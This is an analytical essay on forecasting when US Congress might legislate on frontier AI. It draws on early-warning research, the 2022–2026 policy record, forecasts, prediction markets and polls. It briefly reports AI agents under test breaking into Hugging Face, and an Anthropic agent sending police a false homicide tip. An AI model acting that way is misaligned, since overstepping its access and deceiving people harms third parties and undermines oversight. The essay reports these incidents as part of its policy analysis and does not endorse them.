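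Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, objected to the kind of evidence that the climate record offers. The fallacy is named after cases such as a California conviction that the state's supreme court reversed in 1968. A witness at the trial had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But several people in a large city may match the description, and the calculation doesn't show which of them committed the crime.

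Boettiger and Hastings showed the same error in ecology by simulating a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point and any warning would be false. In 266 runs the population collapsed anyway, by chance. They examined only those runs, as a historian of collapses would, and found that variance and autocorrelation had risen beforehand more often than in the simulations as a whole. This is because a population can fall below the threshold by chance only through a quick run of losses, which looks like slow recovery.

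This objection applies to the eight climate shifts, which researchers chose because they had happened. It mostly doesn't apply to the lake experiment, because the researchers picked their lake in advance and also monitored one they left alone, though one lake of each kind is a tiny sample. A history of successful laws has the same problem as the climate record. It can show how often hearings multiplied before a law passed, but it leaves out the cases where hearings multiplied and no law followed, which a forecaster needs to estimate how likely a law is after hearings increase.

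#### Tests from 2026

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on temperature records from five honeybee colonies that collapsed and five that survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Their AUCs ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so at worst they ranked the survivors as more endangered. Average temperature, which fell as colonies weakened, did better, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Ten colonies are too few to estimate any of these numbers precisely.

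Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony heading for collapse, in which slowing down was certain to occur. The warning became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and a year of data was never enough. They therefore separate three conditions: the system can slow down before it tips, the available data can reveal this, and the signal distinguishes cases that tip from those that don't. Most of the early enthusiasm for such warnings was based on the first condition.

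A missing warning signal is also poor evidence of safety. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the signal can disappear in a system with many interacting parts if researchers measure a part other than the one losing stability.

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students who used a mathematics practice programme, was more favourable. It reports that many apparent false alarms came before some other big change, and that about 78% of students who showed early signals moved to a markedly different level of performance. However, counting any major shift as a success, rather than only dropping out, makes success easier to achieve. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) had already shown that slowing down also occurs before changes that are not catastrophic, whenever a system becomes more sensitive to outside disturbance.

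### What carries over to policy windows

The most useful lesson is that a slow build-up of risk may be measurable even when the event that will trigger a crisis is not. Debt and house prices showed the fragility of the American financial system years before anyone could have predicted the month of the crash. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) makes a related distinction for physical systems between how slowly a system recovers and how easily it could leave its present state, and warns against combining the two into a single measure of how close the system is to tipping.

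For policy, the chance of a window in a given year depended on λ, the rate at which shocks arrive, and p, the share of shocks that open a window. Indicators of build-up mostly concern p. They could justify a higher estimate for a two-year Congress as a whole without justifying one for any particular month. Elections and expiring laws are exceptions because their dates are known in advance.

A forecaster should also avoid choosing indicators only because they cause laws. Economists have found that changes in commodity prices affect the risk of conflict, yet Mueller and Rauh found that adding the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports, to the news and conflict history did not consistently improve their forecasts. Neither did adding political institutions, child mortality or wars in neighbouring countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall in export prices doubles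 the monthly risk of an outbreak from 0.2% to 0.4%. Even with this large effect, 249 of every 250 such months would stay peaceful. Conversely, a drop in newspaper stories about trade helped to predict wars, although it does not cause them.

American gun law fits this pattern. Public support surely helped put background checks before Congress, but the number of Republican senators about to retire was probably a better indicator of when a law would pass.

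The finding about ordinary news suggests tracking more than alarming stories. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a long period of calm ends when people begin to describe a subject in new terms. A forecaster could use topic shares to measure whether coverage of an industry is moving away from products and profits, as well as whether coverage of its accidents is growing.

Mueller and Rauh's split between easy and hard cases matters even more. Congress passes a defence authorisation every year and regularly legislates on farming, tax and aviation. A model tested on all subjects together could earn an AUC above 0.9 by predicting new laws on subjects where Congress recently legislated. A first statute on frontier AI is like an outbreak of war after decades of peace, and only a score on first statutes would show whether the model could help forecast one.

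### Where the analogy fails

Critical slowing down is the hardest of these ideas to apply to politics. It applies to a system that rests near a balance point, receives many small disturbances, and drifts slowly towards a threshold while someone takes frequent readings. A political version might be public attention that takes longer to fade after each successive incident. But Congress gets a few large shocks rather than thousands of small ones, an election can change its balance overnight, and most polls repeat a given question a few times a year at most. A one-year record with ten readings a day was too short for a simulated beehive, so a dozen polls are too few. Scheffer and colleagues also expected no warning when a sudden outside event pushes a system over a threshold, and many policy windows open that way.

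Hidden thresholds also make forecasting difficult. Granovetter's two crowds differed by one point in one person's threshold, and no measurement would have distinguished them before the first window broke. A senator's private willingness to be the second Republican to support a bill may likewise leave no record, unlike money owed to a bank.

People react to forecasts of what they will do. Scheffer and colleagues noted that traders who discover a pattern in financial markets soon destroy it by profiting from it. Legislative leaders who see pressure building can hold a symbolic vote, and companies can offer voluntary commitments, so an indicator may stop working once people watch it. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that the past accuracy of their forecasts is a guide to the future only if acting on the forecasts doesn't change how accurate they are.

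These warning signals also do not predict what a window will produce. Slowing down indicates that the present state is losing stability, but not which way the system will go, so even a reliable signal could not show whether to expect a federal testing law or a federal ban on state testing laws.

The largest gap between these studies and AI governance is in the number of events. Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 outbreaks and Greenwood and colleagues had 50 crises, but there is no federal AI statute of the relevant kind. The only way to test an indicator before relying on it is to use events from other subjects. A researcher could choose 100 subjects without regard to whether laws followed, for example from the headings in an old index of congressional hearings, and record for each two-year Congress whether a first binding statute passed on each subject. Twenty Congresses would give up to 2,000 cases.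 If 3% of 2,000 cases contained a first statute, there would be 60 events, slightly more than the 50 financial crises. The researcher would have to decide what counts as binding, much as financial historians have to decide what counts as a crisis. The three crisis lists that Greenwood and colleagues compared put the yearly rate at 2.6%, 3.6% and 4.0%, and their main result broadly held on all three.

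## AI policy from 2022 to 2026 compared with earlier forecasts

People have published forecasts about AI policy since at least 2023, and enough has happened to check some of them. Political attention to AI rose sharply three times: after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the presidency changed hands in January 2025, and after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in July 2026. Each episode could count as a window. Congress imposed no duties on frontier developers during any of them, though other bodies changed the rules each time.

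### After ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

The European Union already had a bill when ChatGPT came out, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier, in April 2021. The draft set rules by use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter duties than software for recommending films, and it contained nothing specific about a model that could do both. After ChatGPT, that gap was hard to defend. Member states asked for rules on general-purpose systems in December 2022, and the European Parliament added duties on their developers in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct in November 2023, but negotiators kept them in the deal they reached that December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the largest must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in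 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

The bill was public and unfinished in 2022, so a forecaster could reasonably have guessed that politicians would write their response to any new alarm into it. The forecaster could not have known that a chatbot would cause the alarm.

The United States had no such bill, and President Joe Biden acted by executive order. His October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests on them. His administration also asked Congress to legislate. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on returning to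 office in January 2025.

Governments also held summits in Britain, South Korea and France, none of which produced a treaty. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they set themselves. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

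California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Under the bill, developers who spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to test it for catastrophic risks and be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and instead asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report*. The window therefore closed at different times in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, with the passage of the law in the first, the veto in the second and an election in the third.

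### A window for loosening, 2025

In 2025 the main federal effort was to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes the order as a stopgap that even its supporters expected a law to replace, and writes that experts disputed its legality.

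Meanwhile, the two most important state laws on frontier AI became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act, a similar law. A forecast of either "tighter" or "looser" American AI policy in 2025 would have been partly right. Even the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the AI Act's duties.

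The window opened with a scheduled event, a change of administration, which brought in people who already had a preferred solution. They tried twice to get it through Congress and failed both times, even though their party controlled both chambers. This is a reason not to assume that a change of majority will produce a law.

### Break-ins, warnings and an election, 2026

Obernolte and Trahan had released their proposal by 4 June 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in soon affected the drafting of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, now called the FRONTIER Act. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes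 for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The political peak came in September. It began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that went viral. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people familiar with talks between Senators Klobuchar, Thune and Ted Cruz who said the resignation was the main motive for the safety bill the three were negotiating. If they are right, an insider's account of the danger did more to start those talks than the break-in did. That fits the argument that people have to interpret an event before it works as a warning.

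Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI matched Amodei's commitments the same day, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. Four paying customers sued, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and three days later said it would not release its newest model.

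Semafor's coverage shows Senate efforts on an AI safety bill going from gaining momentum to stalling in 19 days. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

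The obstacles to legislation were visible from the start. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and Speaker Johnson said they were overstated. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but members left anyway. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

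On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The signing can't have caused the Senate talks to stall, because the stall had already been reported early that morning. But the expectation of an accord could have contributed by reducing pressure on Congress, since Johnson had announced the White House meeting two weeks earlier.

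Action continued outside Congress. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that twenty governments and the EU adopted a call for control of frontier models. In October the White House created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose assessment of AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission to OpenAI and Anthropic, ten voluntary federal practices for handling incidents, and a new series of disclosures, including one that an Anthropic agent had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.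 By then most members of Congress were at home campaigning.

Democrats won the November elections with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith point out that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. However, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state argued, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

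The most active AI dispute in Congress's current lame-duck session is over chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia has produced a bipartisan push for tighter export controls in the defence bill. That must-pass bill was moving through Congress at the right time for chip controls, while the FRONTIER Act had no such bill to attach to in September.

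### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a two-day workshop in spring 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy took part. Each published figure is the median answer to one question, and on average only five or six people answered each question. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

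The workshop's main policy conclusion was that meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely, and that an AI incident would make it more likely. Action counted as meaningful if it "non-trivially reduces existential risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Candidates included limits on computing power, firmware requirements for chips and licences for large data centres.

| Question | Forecast, 2023 | Record to 5 December 2026 |
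|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | None |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Imposed by the October 2023 order, rescinded in January 2025 |
| US restrictions on models' programming interfaces, to stop self-improvement, by 2027 | 7% | None |
| Joint statement by three of the largest labs committing to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Arguable since the Seoul summit of May 2024 |
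| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | None yet |

On a plain reading, the second event happened within about six months of a forecast that put its probability at 15%. The main conclusion still holds only if the reporting duty reduced existential risk trivially or not at all, which no public record can settle. People will judge the workshop wrong about the order if they think governments must know about training runs before they can control them, and right if they think a duty that lasted little more than a year achieved nothing.

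The choice has a large effect on the workshop's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Assuming nothing unexpected happens in December, the workshop also scores 0.25 on the first three questions in the table if the order counts as required reporting. The score drops to 0.017 if the order doesn't count, perhaps because the question-writer had lasting rules in mind.

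The question about joint statements has the same problem. The Seoul companies promised to hold back models in some circumstances, but each chose its own thresholds. In September 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, one fewer company than the question required. The White House accord had enough signatories, but it consisted mostly of oversight and audits.

The conditional forecast is the most relevant to warning shots. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, compared with 10% without that condition. They defined such a catastrophe as a disaster, or a cluster of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express public concern. This is a low bar for a catastrophe, and participants put the chance of one by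 2030 at 80%.

The events of 2026 came too late to settle that question, but they bear on the reasoning behind it, which was that an incident would turn proposals outside the political mainstream into law. The July break-in brought drafting, talks, an accord, subpoenas and lawsuits, but no cap on computing power. This isn't much of a surprise, since even the workshop put the chance of such a cap after an incident at only 30%.

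### Leicht's calendar

In early 2026 Leicht divided American AI politics into three phases: deadlock until the midterms, a brief window after the new Congress is sworn in, and disorder once the presidential primaries get going, around late 2027. The primaries would close the window because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have reason not to settle it first.

The deadlock occurred when Leicht predicted. This gives Leicht's view only slight support, because a forecaster using only a 10% yearly base rate would have given deadlock a 90% probability. Even if Leicht had been certain of deadlock, it would have been only 1.11 times as likely on Leicht's view as on the base rate.

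Leicht's reasons were less accurate than the date. Leicht expected Democrats to stall because they could get any 2026 deal on better terms in 2027 and campaign against the industry in the meantime. In September, however, Democrats asked to stay in session, while Republican leaders saw no need for a law. Leicht also expected little else to happen in policy before the midterms apart from litigation over the executive order, which missed California's September laws and the White House accord. The essay did not predict that AI agents would break into anything, but the break-ins did not change the outcome in Congress.

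The forecast of a window in 2027 is the real test of Leicht's argument from the primaries, because most laws pass in the second year of a term. A frontier AI law passed by Congress in 2027 would favour Leicht's argument, while one passed in the lame-duck session of 2028 would fit the usual pattern. However, Leicht gave no probabilities and wrote only that a window "may open", so the forecast could still be defended if no law passes in 2027.

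Democrats now have a House margin of more than 80 seats, whereas Leicht assumed thin majorities that a few defectors could undo. This ought to make a window last longer than Leicht thought, at least in the House.

### Markets and post-election forecasts

On 30 May, traders on the prediction exchange Polymarket gave a federal AI safety bill a 13% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). Trading had totalled about $99,000 since the market opened in November 2025. Kalshi's market on AI regulation, which had attracted far less money, stood at 17% in early June, according to ClearMarket. Both prices reflect expectations before the shock of the July break-in.

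The two markets also have different criteria for resolving "yes". Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists provisions such as a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems, or a limit on how developers train them. A law that only required companies to publish safety frameworks might not qualify. Under Kalshi's rules, as Solflare reproduces them, some bans on exporting AI software would count. A law restricting such exports to China could therefore resolve Kalshi's market to "yes" without imposing any safety duty on US developers. The chip controls now under discussion concern hardware, so they don't obviously count in either market.

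At a constant rate, Polymarket's 13% would have fallen to about 1.7% by 5 December simply because less time remained. The figure should perhaps be higher, since so many bills pass in lame-duck sessions, but nobody in the Senate seems to be counting on that. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a bill of his own, told Everett and Gold in September that passing an AI law would probably be impossible in the lame duck too.

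Specialists have been as sceptical as the traders, in forecasts that cover longer periods. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar judged comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, and the European panel had doubts about global instruments of AI governance. Neither view can be checked until the 2030s.

Some forecasts made after the election were much bolder. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the vote, Hashim (2026) expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim argued that Democrats, with 56 senators, would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and that the losses would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. Hashim also thought Trump might sign the bill.

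Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, drew a less hopeful conclusion from the history of social media regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his argument that the furious debate over social media after 2016 never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation, and that judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. This is a single case, but it has the relevant features: a widely disliked industry, years of hearings and many bills.

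They disagree mostly about whether the president would veto a bill. Four Republican senators are enough to pass one, but overriding a veto would take 11, plus about 31 Republicans in the House. Leicht thought Trump would probably not use his veto, because it would embarrass Vice President JD Vance's expected presidential campaign. Londono's hopes for a light-touch law depend on the veto threat being real. Trump's record up to September supports Londono, but it predates the defeat.

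Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. On 1 December Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Arguments over who writes the bill could easily use up the few months in Hashim's forecast.

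### Did a window open in 2026?

The same facts support at least four verdicts, depending on the definition.

| What counts as an open window | Verdict on 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senior members of Congress are seriously negotiating a frontier AI bill | Open by 10 September, closed by 29 September |
| The House or Senate passes duties on frontier developers | Part of the quiet period |
| Any American government changes rules that bear on frontier AI | Open, with California's September laws as the clearest case |
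| A statute follows the July break-in after the sort of delay seen in past crises | Undecided |

The last row matters because five months is a short time for a crisis to produce a statute or treaty. Of the seven crises in the earlier list that led to one, four took eight months or more. Someone who declared the Exxon Valdez window shut in August 1989, five months after the spill, would have been wrong, because the statute passed a year later.

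For a federal statute, 2026 is best read as part of the quiet period, with a fast build-up near the end. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had officials' attention by September and several proposals were in circulation, though neither party had united behind one. The politics stream was missing altogether, because the president, the Speaker and the Senate's Republican leaders either opposed a law or had no bill they could bring to a vote. A period of unusual attention ended, but it is a stretch to say that a window opened and closed, because a major change was never really possible that September.

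Later events may change this reading. If Congress passes a frontier AI law in spring 2027, most writers will date the window from July 2026 and treat September as a first attempt, much as writers on the Enron law treat the House bill that stalled until WorldCom's admission. If nothing passes by 2029, September 2026 will look like another false alarm. Those writers will know the outcome, so a forecaster should record the present judgment and the definition it relies on before the new Congress sits.

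### What four years in one country can show

Three episodes without a federal statute are weak evidence of how often a window produces one. Even if the true rate were 60%, three independent episodes would all fail to produce one about 6% of the time. These episodes weren't independent, because the same technology drove all of them and some of the same legislators blocked or promoted bills throughout. Also, nobody chose the episodes by a rule fixed in advance.

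A short record is better for ruling out strong claims than for establishing them. In September 2026 there had been a serious incident, AI companies were publicly alarmed and a bipartisan draft existed, but Congress passed no AI law that autumn. Those three conditions are therefore not enough to produce a quick statute when the people who control the floor are unwilling to take one up. Presidents and states changed the rules in each of the three episodes, so inaction by Congress does not mean that policy is standing still. Defeated proposals also came back quickly in another form. SB 1047's subject returned as SB 53 within a year, and opponents of state laws moved from a budget bill to a defence bill to an executive order in about seven months.

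Comparing the EU with the US helps test whether groundwork matters more than the size of a shock, because ChatGPT became available in both places in the same week. The EU already had a bill in progress and added binding duties to it, while the US had no bill and relied on an executive order that lasted until the next president took office. This fits the view that groundwork matters more, but the EU also has no filibuster or presidential veto and regulates products more readily, so it might have acted first even without its head start.

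## Polls, incident counts and other signals available for AI

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, three times the share of the previous December. The Senate's talks on a safety bill had already stalled by then, so anyone using this poll to detect an opening window would have got the strongest reading too late.

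Most of the other public data series on AI described below have risen since 2022. A series is useful in a quiet period only if it moves before policy does, and moves less often in years when no window follows than in years when one does.

### How far one signal should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio combines both requirements, as it did for warnings of banking crises. Suppose, for illustration, that a signal appears in 60% of the years just before a window and in 20% of other years. Its likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so seeing the signal would raise a 10% forecast to 25% (from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9).

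The signal's absence is also evidence. The signal is missing in 40% of years before a window and 80% of other years, a ratio of 0.5, so a year without it should lower the forecast from 10% to about 5%. A forecaster who raises an estimate when the signal appears but doesn't lower it when the signal is absent will overestimate the chance of a window, and the error will grow with every quiet year.

A second signal of equal strength would raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%, if the two signals were independent, meaning that the first does not help predict the second either among years before a window or among other years. But if both mostly reflect the same news, then among years in which the first signal appeared, the second might also appear in 91% of those before a window and 70% of the others. The second signal's ratio would then be only 1.3, and the forecast would rise from 25% to about 30%.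 All these figures are invented.

Most AI signals are closer to redundant than to independent. The July break-in and the September warnings fed newspaper coverage, polls and speeches in Congress. A forecaster who treated three such signals as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would go from 10% to 75% on what may be a single piece of evidence.

There is no federal AI statute to test each series against, so the record from 2023 to 2026 allows only a rougher check of whether the series moved before, at the same time as or after the policy changes that did happen.

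### Incidents and press coverage

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects reports of harm involving AI, largely from news stories. Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* publishes totals from it, with 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The latest total is always provisional because contributors keep adding older cases. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023, but the growth rate in the next edition implied about 149.

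The number of reported AI incidents rose in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs. It also rose in 2024 and 2025, while the federal government moved from that order to trying to stop states from regulating AI. Because the count rises every year, an increase doesn't help distinguish one year from another. Policy may also raise the count, since laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to report incidents that might otherwise have stayed private.

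The main flaw of the incident count is that it gives unlike events equal weight. A fake video of a politician and the July break-in at Hugging Face can each be one entry. A better series would count only serious cases of a chosen kind, such as AI agents accessing systems without permission, and record how much harm each case did and how far it spread.

Press coverage is easier to follow month by month. GDELT, a public database of world news, lets anyone calculate the share of stories that mention AI. Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much they have heard about AI, which indicates how much of the coverage reaches them. The share answering "a lot" was 26% in December 2022, 33% in August 2023 and 47% in June 2025. It rose alongside the first burst of policy and kept rising as federal policy shifted towards looser rules. In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the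 news that AI companies wanted a slowdown (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Reuters).

A popular new chatbot and a break-in both produce headlines, but they push legislators in different directions. The mix of topics is therefore worth tracking along with the volume of coverage, as it was in the forecasts of civil war.

### Broad support and low priority

Pew's question on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI is one of the longer-running poll questions on the subject. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern and policy activity both rose after ChatGPT's release, but concern then stayed flat while the federal government reversed direction on AI policy. The poll would not have helped anyone predict the 2025 campaign against state AI laws.

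By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking about AI almost weekly. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report the answers. Reuters/Ipsos asked in September about an AI slowdown, in October about regulation, and just before the midterm elections about what would decide people's votes. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the October answers, and *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports the pre-election ones.

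| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | Yes: 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
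| Navigator, early October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |
| Navigator, early October | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | Inflation 61%, jobs and the economy 44%, health care 41%, AI 21% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | What is the top issue in deciding your vote? | Cost of living 48%, democratic norms 26%, immigration 13% |

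Small changes in wording can produce large differences in poll results. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in the Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people choose the three bodies they would most trust with the job, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts. Results vary even on a familiar subject like the economy. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important, then cites 84% from a Pew poll the same month. Forecasters should therefore compare results only when the same pollster asked the same question.

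Poll changes of a few points need careful interpretation. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be noise. Navigator's priority figure rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, which is too large a change to dismiss as noise.

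Support for more regulation, Navigator's other series, rose only from 60% in December to 66% in October, while the share putting AI in their top five tripled. People can want a rule without caring much whether they get it, and a question about support doesn't make them choose between issues as a top-five list does. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's ranking of election issues. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll before the vote, the top three answers took 87%, leaving 13% for all other issues, including AI.

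Members of Congress have reason to pay more attention to whether AI affects people's votes than to whether people support AI rules, because a voter who favours rules but votes on grocery prices won't punish them for inaction. Neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

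Americans who support regulation also disagree about what it should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on competing with China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Many of the 66% who want more regulation in principle could still oppose a particular bill once they learned its drawbacks.

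Congress regularly passes bills on subjects that few voters think about, provided that nobody powerful objects. But when leaders do object, as they did in September 2026, supporters need voters who care enough to make objecting politically risky. Before the 2022 gun law, support for background checks had barely changed, but public attention didn't fade as it usually had.

### Does worry about AI appear under other names?

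Leicht argues that issue polls underestimate concern about AI because people report it as concern about jobs, inequality, the power of technology companies or damage to the environment. If that is right, a 21% priority score leaves out many people who worry about work or electricity bills partly because of AI. More concern about AI could be counted under children's safety, which Leicht sees as the most likely vehicle for a federal AI bill.

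The claim is best supported on jobs. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters said AI threatened American workers, compared with 74% for foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Navigator Research found that 49% of economically anxious people were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those confident about the economy or their own finances. That fits Leicht's argument, although a generally pessimistic person might give gloomy answers to both questions.

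There is also decent evidence of public concern about AI's environmental effects and local costs. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about the environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Just before the election, 42% of registered voters called limits on building data centres very important or the most important issue, slightly more than the 38% who said the same of keeping transgender athletes out of women's sports. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72% oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

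The evidence on corporate power is weaker. In September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but people can think companies careless without thinking them too powerful. The autumn polls offer almost no evidence about children. A schoolteacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that protecting children and teenagers was urgent, but this is only one person's view.

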